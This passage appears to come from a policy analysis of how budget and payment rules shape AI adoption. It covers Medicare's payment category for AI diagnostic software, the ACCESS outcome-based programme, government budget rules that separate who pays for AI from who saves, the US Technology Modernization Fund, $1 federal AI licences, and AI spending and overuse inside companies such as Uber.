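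For patients admitted to hospital, Medicare sometimes offers a temporary supplement called a new technology add-on payment. In August 2026 Aidoc announced one for software that checks CT scans of the body for a range of urgent problems, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). Amol Navathe, a physician and economist who was vice-chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explained in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that a product qualifies only if it adds substantially to the hospital's costs. A developer who could sell software cheaply may therefore gain by charging more.

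### Software as a medical service

Most of the software on Medicare's new list analyses scans, heart tracings or other test results for outpatients. Medicare pays for hospital outpatient care by sorting services into groups and setting one price per group, based largely on what hospitals spend on staff, equipment and supplies. That method works badly for software, because a hospital may pay for an algorithm by subscription, by licence or per use, and none of those prices is a good guide to what the algorithm costs to run.

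In July 2026 CMS proposed an interim arrangement for 2027 that would apply to a payment system covering about 3,500 hospitals, according to its *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

First, CMS named the category "software as a medical service" (SaMS). It covers clinical software that uses an algorithm to analyse a patient's data and produces a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation, but not billing software or electronic records. CMS had previously called the category "software as a service", the technology industry's term for any program rented over the internet.

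CMS then listed 36 billing codes that would belong to the category. *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a post on the policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy, describes a varied list that includes automated retinal analysis, the coronary blood-flow software, fracture-risk scores, eye-movement tests for concussion and maps of prostate cancer.

Medicare already paid hospitals separately for 21 of these 36 codes, in the same groups as ordinary clinical services. CMS proposed moving them to groups reserved for new technology at about their 2026 prices, so hospitals would earn roughly the same for using these tools (Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026)). For other codes, Medicare sometimes includes the software in the price of the scan, and CMS proposed no change. It considered always including the software but feared that patients would lose access.

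Software that Medicare pays for separately would also carry a new marker, "O1". The marker would let Medicare track the claims, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. It may also help researchers, who have so far had to search for scattered codes to count the use of medical AI.

CMS proposed moving ten codes for algorithms that reinterpret laboratory data, such as a second computer reading of a genome sequence, out of the laboratory price list. Becker's notes in *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* that some Medicare patients could then start to owe money for these analyses, because they pay a share of outpatient services but nothing towards most laboratory tests.

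CMS finalised the outpatient rule on 3 November 2026. In it, Medicare recognised software as a medical service for payment purposes, but officials were still asking the industry how to value some of these tools (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*). The counts of 36 and 21 come from the July proposal, and the final list may differ.

The new category may reassure developers that Medicare will keep paying, but it changes little in a hospital's finances in 2027. CMS raised but postponed the larger question of whether to pay the full price for software used alongside another procedure or to apply the discount it uses for some combined procedures, which typically halves the price of the cheaper one. Since hospitals nearly always run this software on a scan or test they have just done, a discount could remove much of the income. CMS is also wary of "per-click" fees, which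 hospitals pay developers for each use. If Medicare pays the hospital for each use too, the hospital and the developer both earn more from every additional scan, whether or not the patient needed the analysis.

Medicare adjusts its outpatient prices so that paying separately for AI software does not raise total spending. Higher payments for software therefore mean slightly lower payments for everything else, and hospitals that use no AI would help pay for those that do. Hospitals are also losing income elsewhere. The 2027 proposal would cut what Medicare pays for X-rays, CT scans and other imaging without contrast dye at many off-campus hospital clinics. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that CMS moderated the changes hospitals opposed but kept them largely intact.

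### Paying for something that costs almost nothing to repeat

Kottilil and Navathe argued in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that Medicare should pay for AI based on desired outcomes rather than the inputs a service uses. Navathe told Penn LDI that prices based on human time and skill fit AI badly and may lead to overuse, because software can handle another patient at almost no cost.

Navathe compares AI with prescription drugs, which are expensive to develop and cheap to manufacture. Insurers limit the use of drugs by making patients pay part of the price. But a drug stays the same after approval, while a developer can change its software every few months, so a price that matched the benefit last year may not match it now. Navathe therefore wants regulators to require evidence of a clinical benefit. A billing code, the usual route to a fee, does not require such evidence. Medicare can limit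 coverage of an unproven service to patients in a trial or registry, but it has rarely done so because the process is slow and complicated. Navathe thinks Congress may have to give Medicare new authority to weigh effectiveness.

Requiring evidence would have stopped or at least delayed the mammography fee, but it would not have helped retinal screening, which had good evidence and too little money. Raising the fee would have helped, but at a cost, as the retinal example shows. Suppose the practice has 1,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 600 are overdue for an eye examination and 400 have recently seen an eye doctor. Its costs are the same as before, and it has to buy the system to receive any payment.

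| Invented example: how the insurer pays | Practice's result if it screens nobody | If it screens the 600 | If it screens all 1,000 | Insurer pays if 600 are screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 per examination | −$20,000 | −$8,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| $45 per examination | −$20,000 | +$4,000 | +$20,000 | $27,000 |
| $24,000 a year, no fee | +$4,000 | +$1,000 | −$1,000 | $24,000 |
| $24,000 a year plus $5 per examination | +$4,000 | +$4,000 | +$4,000 | $27,000 |

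At a $25 fee, the practice does not buy the system, and 600 people go unscreened. At $45 it buys the system, but it earns another $16,000 by screening 400 people who gain almost nothing. Under a fixed yearly payment, every examination costs the practice money, so it earns most by not using the camera. With a mixed payment, the insurer spends the same $27,000 as under the $45 fee, but the practice neither gains nor loses by screening one more person, so it can decide whom to screen on medical grounds.

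The general argument for mixed payment predates medical AI. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior under Prospective Reimbursement*, showed that doctors who care about patients but care more about their hospital's finances will provide too little care under a fixed payment and too much if the insurer reimburses every cost. Combining the two can bring them close to the right amount.

AI makes the fixed part of the payment more important because so much of the cost comes before the first use. It also makes the fee harder to set. If the cost of each examination falls from $5 to $2, a practice gains $1,200 from the 400 unnecessary examinations under the mixed payment, compared with $17,200 under the $45 fee. An outdated mixed payment therefore does less harm than an outdated fee. The insurer still has to know roughly what the system costs to install, and practices that want a larger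 fixed payment have an incentive to exaggerate that cost.

Medicare has recently seen the overuse side of this trade-off with remote monitoring. A device such as a blood-pressure cuff sends a patient's readings to a provider. The health department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of Medicare patients receiving this service rose from about 55,000 in 2019 to about 570,000 in 2022, and that payments grew from $15 million to more than $300 million. The pandemic accounts for some of that growth, but about 43% of the patients did not receive all three parts of the service (setting up the device, supplying it and using the readings to manage treatment). In July 2026 CMS proposed tighter requirements for these payments.

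### ACCESS and payment for results

Medicare began testing another approach in July 2026. ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) is a voluntary ten-year programme that pays organisations for managing a patient's chronic condition. It pays the full amount only if the patient's health meets a set goal, such as lower blood pressure or less pain. *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (Sutton and Shiff, 2025) describes the design. Sutton and Shiff run the CMS innovation centre and its AI work, so the paper is the agency's own case for the programme.

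ACCESS has four tracks. Two cover the heart, kidneys and metabolism, one for early problems such as high blood pressure and one for established disease such as diabetes. The others cover long-term muscle and joint pain, and depression and anxiety. Sutton and Shiff estimate that more than two-thirds of people on Medicare have at least one of these conditions. An organisation has to manage all the conditions in its track, but can do so in person, by video or through software that sends messages and adjusts treatment. It isn't paid per message or appointment, so it gains nothing by running the software more often than the patient needs.

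Medicare withholds half of the payment until the results are in. Suppose the full payment were $300 a year and looking after a patient cost a company $200. If the patient met the goal, the company would make $100. If not, it would receive $150 and lose $50. If Medicare judged each patient separately, the company would break even by succeeding with one patient in three. It would also need enough cash to cover $50 per patient while it waited for the results.

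Suppose an ordinary practice did the same for a patient who used to come in for three $100 visits a year and no longer needs them. Even with a good result, the practice would be $200 worse off unless it could fill the appointments with other patients. ACCESS therefore suits new companies, which have no visits to lose, better than existing hospitals and practices, and this is a large part of why it might work. In the model of provider resistance, an organised group of doctors holds back AI that replaces paid work, but under ACCESS patients can enrol directly with a participating organisation without asking a doctor who would lose the visits.

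The programme also pays primary-care doctors for cooperating. They can refer patients, receive updates on them and bill a new fee for reviewing those updates and coordinating care. This is a small side payment of the kind Coase's argument predicts, although Medicare sets the amount and doctors cannot bargain for more.

More than 150 organisations have joined, and several large private insurers have pledged to offer similar payments by 2028. The pledges matter because a practice would struggle to redesign care for only its Medicare patients. They also give new companies a larger market over which to spread the cost of developing software. But the pledges leave insurers free to set low payments.

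ACCESS is too new for anyone to know whether it improves health, and its measure of success could overstate its effect. People often join a programme when their blood pressure is unusually high, and their next reading tends to be lower even without treatment. If Medicare pays for the improvement, it will pay for some that would have happened anyway. Organisations also have a reason to seek out patients who are likely to improve. Medicare will publish each organisation's results adjusted for how ill its patients are, which should help, but no adjustment can account for everything a company can learn about patients before enrolling them.

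An earlier Medicare programme had the opposite problem, that few organisations found payment for results worth the trouble. The Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program, which began in 2018, paid for a course on diet and exercise according to attendance and weight loss. RTI International, a research institute that evaluated the programme for Medicare, counted fewer than 5,000 participants by the end of 2021, although millions of older Americans have prediabetes. From 2024 Medicare paid a fee for each session attended and kept an extra payment for weight loss, in effect moving to a mixed payment because payment for results had attracted too few suppliers. Software might do better under the same rules than a course that needs a room and a coach, since it can reach patients across the country at little extra cost.

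### The November 2026 roadmap

In November 2026 CMS published a roadmap for clinical AI, and Bettelheim's account suggests that the agency would rather pay for results than pay a fee for each tool. CMS proposes outcome-based payments for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. It wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and work with states to test other payments in Medicaid. It also told Bettelheim that future payment could go through redesigned accountable care organisations and insurance products.

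The agency sets a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, meaning it would compare AI with the care patients now get, including delays and avoidable mistakes, and not with perfect care. Adoption would stay voluntary and start with lower-risk uses, and AI would gain more autonomy as evidence accumulated. For tools like the ones that adjust blood-pressure drugs, the degree of autonomy may determine how much an outcome payment is worth to the provider. If a clinician has to approve every change, the provider still has to pay for the clinician's time and keeps less of the payment.

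The roadmap sets a direction for payment but does not itself fund anything. Bettelheim asks whether rural and safety-net hospitals have the money and staff to adopt AI. Payment for results makes adoption harder for them, because they would have to spend first and wait for half of the money, and they have the least cash to cover the wait. Medicare could also pay too much, because its prices may still assume that a doctor does work AI has taken over. Providers would then adopt such tools quickly and keep the difference until CMS recalculated the prices.

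Extending ACCESS to primary care would also test its main advantage, which is that it has so far relied on companies that lose no income when patients make fewer visits. Primary-care practices still earn much of their income from visits, so they would join only if the payment for results covered the income they gave up as well as the cost of the software.

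## Why do public agencies rarely keep the savings AI produces?

A legislature decides in advance how much a public agency may spend and on what, so the savings from a new tool often end up in a budget the agency cannot use. Medicare can give a hospital a share of what AI saves by changing what it pays the hospital, but most public agencies have no insurer or customer who could offer them such a deal.

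### How budget rules separate costs from savings

In the United States, Congress funds most agencies' operations through annual appropriations, laws that allow spending for a stated purpose and period. An agency may have one account for technology, another for staff and a third for the benefits it pays out, and it needs legal authority to move money between them. Everyone who qualifies for benefits usually has a right to payment, so the total rises and falls with the number of claims, and the agency has no fixed sum to underspend and keep.

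Suppose an agency spends $2 million from its technology account on software that flags claims likely to be wrong, and wrongful benefit payments fall by $5 million. The government as a whole is $3 million better off, but the agency has $2 million less for replacing old computers or answering calls, and it cannot spend the $5 million. The table compares this result with the results under other rules.

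| Invented example, in $ million | Agency's budget | Rest of government | Government as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency keeps none of the saving (the usual rule) | −2.00 | +5.00 | +3.00 |
| Agency keeps a quarter | −0.75 | +3.75 | +3.00 |
| Agency keeps two-fifths | 0 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| Central fund lends the $2 million and the agency repays all of it | −2.00 | +5.00 | +3.00 |
| Central fund lends the $2 million and the agency repays half | −1.00 | +4.00 | +3.00 |

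The agency breaks even only if it keeps two-fifths of the saving. Under the usual rule it keeps none, so in the threshold model it would buy the software only if the software were free. A loan helps an agency that has no money this year, but an agency that must repay it in full still loses $2 million.

Real agencies are less indifferent than this. American law requires them to estimate and reduce improper payments, and their managers do not want to pay fraudulent claims. But the congressional committees that set agency budgets face a similar split. If a committee approves more money for administration, budget scoring rules generally prevent it from using the resulting savings in benefit payments to offset that spending under its own limit.

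The Social Security Administration has had this problem for decades. It regularly checks whether people on disability benefits still qualify. It pays the staff who do the checks from a limited yearly budget, while the savings go to the funds that pay the benefits. The agency has long estimated that the checks save several dollars for each dollar spent. Yet after a special allocation for them ended in 2002, it did far fewer, and the backlog grew to about 1.3 million. In 2011 Congress agreed to allow spending on the checks above its general limits, and from 2014 it provided the full amount, which the agency could not spend on anything else. The agency cleared the backlog by 2018, though it still did not keep the savings.

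Money budgeted for a single year usually lapses if the agency has not committed it by the end of the financial year on 30 September. An agency that saves on staff in August cannot set the money aside for software next spring. The deadline can also rush purchases. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that the technology projects they bought in that week got substantially lower quality ratings.

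An agency can more easily keep savings in its own running costs, but perhaps only for a year. Suppose an agency spends $2 million once on software that cuts its paperwork costs by $1 million a year for five years. If Congress lowers the agency's budget by $1 million from the second year on, the agency keeps only $1 million of the $5 million saved and loses $1 million on the project. Congress has a good reason to do this, because taxpayers gain little from efficiency if budgets never fall. If Congress waited one more year, the agency would break even and taxpayers would still get $3 million.

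A treasury can also cut a department's budget before AI has saved any money. In March 2025 the British government told departments to lower their administration budgets by 15% by 2030. A department facing such a cut has a strong reason to look for savings, since each pound it saves on paperwork is one it need not cut elsewhere, but it also has less money to spend on AI.

The staff needed to make a new AI tool work may also lose from it, because saving on salaries usually means cutting jobs. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) promoted AI while it was cutting the federal workforce. Drawing on interviews with federal technologists, Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) suggests that employees in key positions may have delayed pilots or quietly blocked them. These employees resemble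 the radiologists in the model of provider resistance. Brookings describes this resistance as likely but does not measure how common it was.

### The £45 billion estimate

The British government estimates that fully digitising public services would bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. The figure, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), covers other kinds of digitisation as well as AI.

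A cashable saving is money that somebody can take out of a budget. Most of the £45 billion may not be cashable. *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector*, by the data policy campaign group Connected by Data, gives a breakdown that the group obtained informally: £36 billion from more productive staff, £6 billion from less fraud and £4 billion from changes to services. On those rounded figures, nearly four-fifths of the benefit is staff time.

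Suppose software saves each of 100 caseworkers 20 minutes in a working day of seven and a half hours. That adds up to the working time of between four and five people, but the office spends less only if it leaves posts empty. If it has a backlog, it will probably use the time to clear cases faster. Connected by Data expects most public bodies to do this, because so many services cannot keep up with demand. The public then waits less, but the Treasury gets no money back.

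The time AI saves may also be worth less than the large totals suggest. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, calculated that central government handles about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year, 84% of them highly automatable. Saving one minute on each automatable transaction would free about 1,200 working years. Connected by Data values that time at £29 million, based on a junior administrator's salary. Better software would save more than a minute, but even half an hour per transaction would be worth less than £1 billion.

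Some uses of AI do save cash. British benefit offices overpaid £9.7 billion through fraud and error in 2023–24, and software that prevents some of those overpayments saves public money. This saving has the same problem as the one in the invented example, because benefit payments are not covered by the limit on what the Department for Work and Pensions may spend on running itself. The Treasury has dealt with this by giving the department extra money for fraud work in return for a forecast fall in overpayments.

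Automating jobs such as answering calls and typing in paper forms can also produce cash savings if demand is steady. But the work and pensions department cut its most junior grades by 63% between 2010 and 2024, so Connected by Data suspects that the easiest savings have gone. A third possibility is to clear backlogs that cost money while people wait. If software speeds up the assessment of an elderly patient who needs care at home, the patient leaves hospital sooner. But the health service gets the bed back, even though the local council does the assessment.

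For the 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for the following years, the Treasury asked that investment cases show a cashable return within three years. This requirement protects the public from optimistic promises about freed time, but it also rules out much preventive work. Connected by Data gives the example of Sure Start, a programme for young children and their families, whose returns in lower crime and higher tax revenue arrive over a child's whole life.

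### What British reviews found about funding

British departments receive capital money, for buying or building assets, separately from money for salaries, subscriptions and other running costs. AI suppliers mostly charge by subscription or by use, so a department needs money for running costs to buy from them. According to DSIT, this money made up less than half of central government's digital funding in the 2021 spending review, compared with 78% at similar organisations. Only one in five of the public-sector leaders it surveyed thought the funding model let them invest in digital services and run them effectively.

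The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) reports accounts of departments that won approval for software as a capital project, found that it was really a subscription, and then struggled to move the money out of the capital budget. Departments also treated the cost of running a service as something they could cut during the year to meet short-term savings targets. Business cases for experimental projects, including those using generative AI, required benefit forecasts that nobody could honestly make. The review drew on 18 survey replies, 21 interviews and a few workshops, so it is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

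Limits on staff numbers distort spending in a similar way. DSIT found that these limits had made contractors easier to hire than permanent staff, although the average contractor in central government costs three times as much a year as a civil servant. A manager who saved money by replacing contractors with employees might therefore exceed the limit.

In *Rewiring the state* (2026), Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put funding for running costs at 43–46% of digital spending and asked the government to raise that share to 75% by the end of the current spending period. It also called the £45 billion claim unsupported and listed such hype among the barriers to reform.

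Departments would struggle to show what they have saved so far. Officials who reviewed digital spending found that most business cases included no agreed measures for tracking benefits. The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, found in *Government services* (2025) that departments watch their total spending but lack the detailed costs needed to find productivity gains. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote in early 2026 that the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and when the expected gains would arrive. Savings from reducing fraud are the part of the estimate most easily turned into cash, yet Computer Weekly (2026) reports that the committee doubted whether all public bodies were set up to save up to £6 billion a year through data analytics.

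If a treasury cannot measure a saving, it cannot claim it or return part of it to the department that paid for the AI. The government plans to release money for digital work in stages, as projects show progress. That would help departments start projects with uncertain benefits, but it would not give them a share of savings made elsewhere.

The spending review can widen the gap between who pays and who benefits. City AM's *We talked to 12 permanent secretaries about how to rewire the state*, an opinion piece linked to a report produced with Amazon's cloud business, notes that the Treasury negotiates with each department separately. Better schooling might reduce spending on prisons, benefits and health care, but the education department has to justify the cost in its own negotiation. Amazon gains if governments spend more on technology, but the description of how departments negotiate does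 not depend on that interest.

### When one level of government pays and another saves

Since 2013, Medicaid in Washington state has paid for coordinators who help people with high medical costs manage their care. Many of these people are also on Medicare, which pays for most of their hospital treatment, so the federal government saves money when they stay well. RTI International, which evaluated the scheme for Medicare, estimated that it saved Medicare more than $100 million over the first several years.

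States normally get no credit for savings in Medicare, but Washington State had agreed beforehand to receive a share if the programme also met quality targets, and it has since received payments. The federal government also pays part of Medicaid's costs, so the state never bore the whole expense. The deal still depended on comparing Washington's patients with similar patients elsewhere, which took years.

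In a British example involving a much simpler tool, Southwark Council in London developed an app to prevent falls among elderly residents, with help from a neighbouring council and a hospital trust. DSIT credits the app with a 25–30% reduction in falls. The health service pays when a fall puts someone in hospital, so much of the saving probably went to the health service, one part of which had supported the work. The reduction in falls is not enough on its own to work out how much money the council or the health service saved.

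### The Technology Modernization Fund

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to lend agencies money for replacing old computer systems. An agency applies with a plan, receives the money in advance and repays it, normally within five years. It may repay from the savings, but it owes the money even if the project saves nothing.

By June 2025 the fund had put $1.03 billion into 68 projects at 40 agencies. *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, found that the projects had saved $13.5 million so far. Most of the promised savings were not yet due. Agencies expected 24 projects to save $1.06 billion in total, with 98% of that coming from projects that finish saving in 2027 or later. Another 37 projects had other aims, such as better security, and were not expected to save money.

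The early results give little reason to trust the forecasts. GAO examined six finished projects that had received $38.5 million from the fund and were expected to save $62 million. By June 2025 they had saved $6.4 million, and only one was expected to save any more. The housing department had borrowed $13.9 million to move off an old mainframe and expected to save $48 million. It later told GAO that moving to the cloud had cost more than planned and that the project would save nothing. In 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs cut its forecast for another project from $210 million to $35 million, which reduces the expected total to about $885 million. One network project at the agriculture department accounts for more than half of that.

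The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the fund, replied that GAO's totals leave out costs that agencies avoided. In GovCIO Media's *Impending TMF Sunset Redirects Federal Modernization Trajectories*, one of the fund's defenders said it had saved Americans 378 million hours of work and billions of dollars. Even if the hours figure is correct, the time citizens save on forms does not give the agency money to repay its loan.

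The fund helps more when an agency's savings arrive late than when they go to someone else. In the invented example, an agency that borrows $2 million and repays it all is no better off for having borrowed. The rules on how much agencies must repay have changed several times. In 2024 GSA set a minimum of half for new projects, and in 2025 it began to favour full repayment again. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) warns that uncertainty over these terms may discourage agency leaders from applying. Higher repayment lets the fund support more projects, but it is least attractive to agencies whose projects save money for someone else.

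The fund has also been unreliable. Congress let the fund's authority to make new awards expire in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September* (2026). It then renewed the authority only until 30 September 2026. PYMNTS reports that Congress has not funded it consistently, and that the administration asked for permission to fill it with other agencies' uncommitted balances, which would have moved some of their unspent money into technology.

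The same 2017 law let 24 large agencies set up working capital funds, accounts in which an agency can keep unspent money and savings for up to three years and spend them on technology. A fund gives money longer before it lapses and could protect savings in an agency's own running costs. The Small Business Administration created the first one, and few other agencies followed in the early years, partly because an agency also needs permission from Congress to move money into its fund. A fund would not help with the $5 million in the invented example, because the agency never had the right to transfer benefit money.

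An older arrangement at the Justice Department suggests that letting agencies carry money over can help. The department may move unspent balances into a fund for technology and other investments. Liebman and Mahoney found that the quality of year-end technology projects dropped at other agencies but not at the Justice Department. The evidence comes from one department, but it is a fairly direct test of the rule.

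### AI licences for a dollar

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government its products for $1, and Google offered its products for $0.47 per agency for a year. The offers came through OneGov, GSA's programme for buying software centrally. Even an agency that keeps none of the savings would buy at a price of zero, and these prices were close to that.

GSA says the AI deals have saved $1.4 billion and cover about 3.5 million federal employees (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). That is about $400 per employee. But Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) notes that GSA calculated the saving against list prices and that nobody has audited it. An agency that would never have paid the list price did not save the difference. The number of employees covered also includes those who never open the software.

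The first offers ended in autumn 2026. From October, OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a 50% discount on usage, with no minimum order, until the end of 2028. Anthropic extended its original terms to the end of October and then moved to a 40% discount on usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has twice extended its $0.47 offer, so agencies still have one nearly free option until 28 February 2027.

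After a year at $1, an agency can still face a large bill at half of list price. Suppose it has 9,000 employees who use a chatbot lightly, at a list price of $10 a month each, and 1,000 who run AI agents for much of the day, at $300 a month each. With a 50% discount, the agency pays about $2.3 million a year, and the heavy users account for 77% of it. Wilkinson quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who also says that a small group of heavy users can drive costs and turn successful adoption into a budgeting problem.

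Annual budgets make such bills harder to manage. Brookings notes that federal budgeting begins about a year and a half before the financial year. Agencies therefore started planning in spring 2025 for the year that began in October 2026, before the $1 offers existed and long before anyone knew what would replace them. Federal law also forbids an agency to spend more than Congress has given it. If use rises quickly, the agency has to ration it or take money from another part of its technology budget, even if the time saved is worth far more than the bill.

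It is too early to tell how many agencies have cut back. GSA's terms with OpenAI should produce some evidence, because they require the company to supply data on usage and savings and include a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Meanwhile, the companies have had a year to make federal employees dependent on their products. Agencies may keep paying because of that dependence, so continued payment would not show that they were recovering the cost in their own budgets.

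### Why federal use has grown anyway

Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses in the lists that 41 federal agencies published for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 total. This growth probably means that agencies don't buy AI only when their own budgets gain. But three administrations in a row have told agencies to adopt AI, and many of the listed uses streamline office work, which benefits the agency and its staff directly. The $1 offers can explain only part of the growth, since they began late in the period.

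Nearly 60% of the listed uses with a reported status were pilots or had not started. If the same proportion holds for the rest, only about 1,500 of the 3,600 were in regular operation. An agency can often find money for a small trial without settling who will pay to run the tool for everyone, so a split between who pays and who benefits could leave many pilots and few full deployments. Brookings puts more weight on slow purchasing, caution and a shortage of skilled staff, any of which would produce the same pattern.

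The totals also depend on what agencies choose to list. Some counted ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Changes in the reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth. Five large agencies reported more than half of all uses, while 11 small agencies together reported 60.

The federal lists of AI uses leave out some of the heaviest use. The Defense Department and certain intelligence agencies do not have to report, and the lists omit the AI that DOGE deployed. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users, none of whom appear in the federal count. An agency that gives a chatbot to its whole workforce may add only one entry to its list. The lists do not record how much money each use saved or which account received it, so nobody can use them to work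 out how much of the benefit agencies keep.

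## Inside a firm, who pays for AI and who keeps the time it saves?

Most companies, like governments, give each department a yearly budget and judge its head on staying within that budget. When the IT department pays for AI that saves time in sales, the split resembles the one between a hospital and an insurer. There is also a split between the company, which pays for the AI, and its staff, who decide how much to use it and what to do with the time it saves.

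### Central budgets and chargeback

Suppose ten departments could all use a system that lets AI search the company's records. It costs $500,000 a year to run, and each department would gain $80,000, so the company would gain a net $300,000. If the IT department pays, it spends $500,000 and its own results look no better, so its head has good reason to put other projects first. If each department buys its own AI, none will spend $500,000 to gain $80,000. They may instead buy ten cheap chatbot subscriptions that can't search the records.

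Uber has built a shared system of this kind. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes a "context graph" that links data from more than 30 internal systems so that AI agents can find what they need. In one test, which Uber chose as an example, a model with the graph answered a question correctly in 38 seconds, while the same model without it worked for 20 minutes and got the answer wrong. A single product team would have little reason to connect 30 systems just to answer its own questions.

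Chargeback is an internal rule under which a department pays for the shared technology it uses. If the IT department in the example charged each of the other departments $50,000, it would break even and each of them would be $30,000 better off. But a flat charge gives staff no reason to use less, because the bill stays the same.

Charging for each use creates the opposite problem. Suppose each query also costs the company one cent in computing, and staff make 5 million queries a year. To recover the $500,000, the IT department has to charge 11 cents a query. Staff then skip a query worth five cents to them, even though it would cost the company only one. If a fifth of the queries disappear, the price has to rise to 13.5 cents, which discourages more of them. A yearly fee plus one cent a query avoids this, for the same reason that a mixed payment worked best in the retinal screening example.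 The company still has to decide each department's share of the yearly fee, and a department that expects to gain little will argue for a small one.

Uber and an unnamed software company, whose AI spending became public in some detail in 2026, did not start with chargeback. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the software company using its internal records. The company gave its developers commercial AI coding tools with no limit on spending.

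### Uber's AI budget

Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in April 2026 that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, according to The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Much of the increase in spending came from Claude Code, a coding tool made by the AI developer Anthropic. Uber had encouraged use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much AI they used, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026).

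Accounts differ on which budget Uber used up. Angelo refers to the budget for AI coding tools, whereas Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) says Uber spent its IT budget in the first quarter. Axios's wording is probably too broad, because Neppalli Naga spoke of an AI budget. Uber did not say how large the budget was. It may have run out because Uber set it too low in 2025, and not only because engineers wasted money.

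Uber's operating chief, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the company's rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. A central budget makes this harder, because the people who know what each task was worth don't see the bill.

Part of the cost was waste that no engineer could see. AI developers charge by the token, and a coding agent sends the whole conversation again at every step. Medisetty found that descriptions of the available tools alone added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to a session's opening prompt, and these were billed again at each step. In one database search, an agent that handled the results itself used 1.4 million tokens, while one that wrote a short program to handle them used 900 tokens.

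Uber now shows engineers the running cost of each session and alerts them when they reach 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending. Engineers need a manager's approval to move to a higher spending tier. Uber also gives simpler tasks to cheaper models. Weekly requests to AI agents rose 9.4-fold between February and August 2026. Medisetty reports that total spending has been roughly stable since April, which covers only part of that period. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by 34% from its peak. Uber made all these changes within a few months, so nobody can tell how much engineers cut back because they could see the price.

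### Why staff overuse AI that is free to them

In the threshold model, an employee whose company pays for AI has a cost close to zero, so almost any benefit is enough for them to adopt it. In this case the split speeds up adoption, and employees can use AI beyond the point where it is worth what the company pays.

Suppose an engineer can give a task to a top model for $5 or to a small one for 50 cents. The top model saves two more minutes of the engineer's time, worth $2 to the company. The engineer chooses the top model, so the company pays $4.50 more to save $2 of time and loses $2.50. At 20 such tasks a day for 220 working days, the loss is $11,000 a year.

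Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while companies' use of tokens grew by 450%. Together these changes would have made the bill 2.75 times as large. A lower price makes more uses worthwhile, so the larger bill is not in itself evidence of overuse.

He and colleagues have better evidence, because they could compare spending with work done. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally checks before the company accepts it. The cost of AI per pull request rose from under $2 to about $19. The extra $814 a month came with about 18 more pull requests, or roughly $45 each, which is usually less than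 the cost of an engineer's time to write one. The spending was a bargain if AI caused the increase and the extra changes were worth making, but neither is certain.

Some companies have gone further and rewarded heavy use. Leaderboards like Uber's gave rise to the word "tokenmaxxing", meaning using as many tokens as possible to look productive. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder version at a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an AI assistant, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required each employee to make 200 queries a month. Those who fell short got a warning the first time and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay if they did so repeatedly.

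Another 40% of staff tried the assistant in the next two months, so the requirement got people started. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% sent no more than 220. Of all queries, 31% were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

In July 2025 the company halved the target to 100. Some branches applied the change at once, and others kept the old target until the end of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare the two groups. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per person a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

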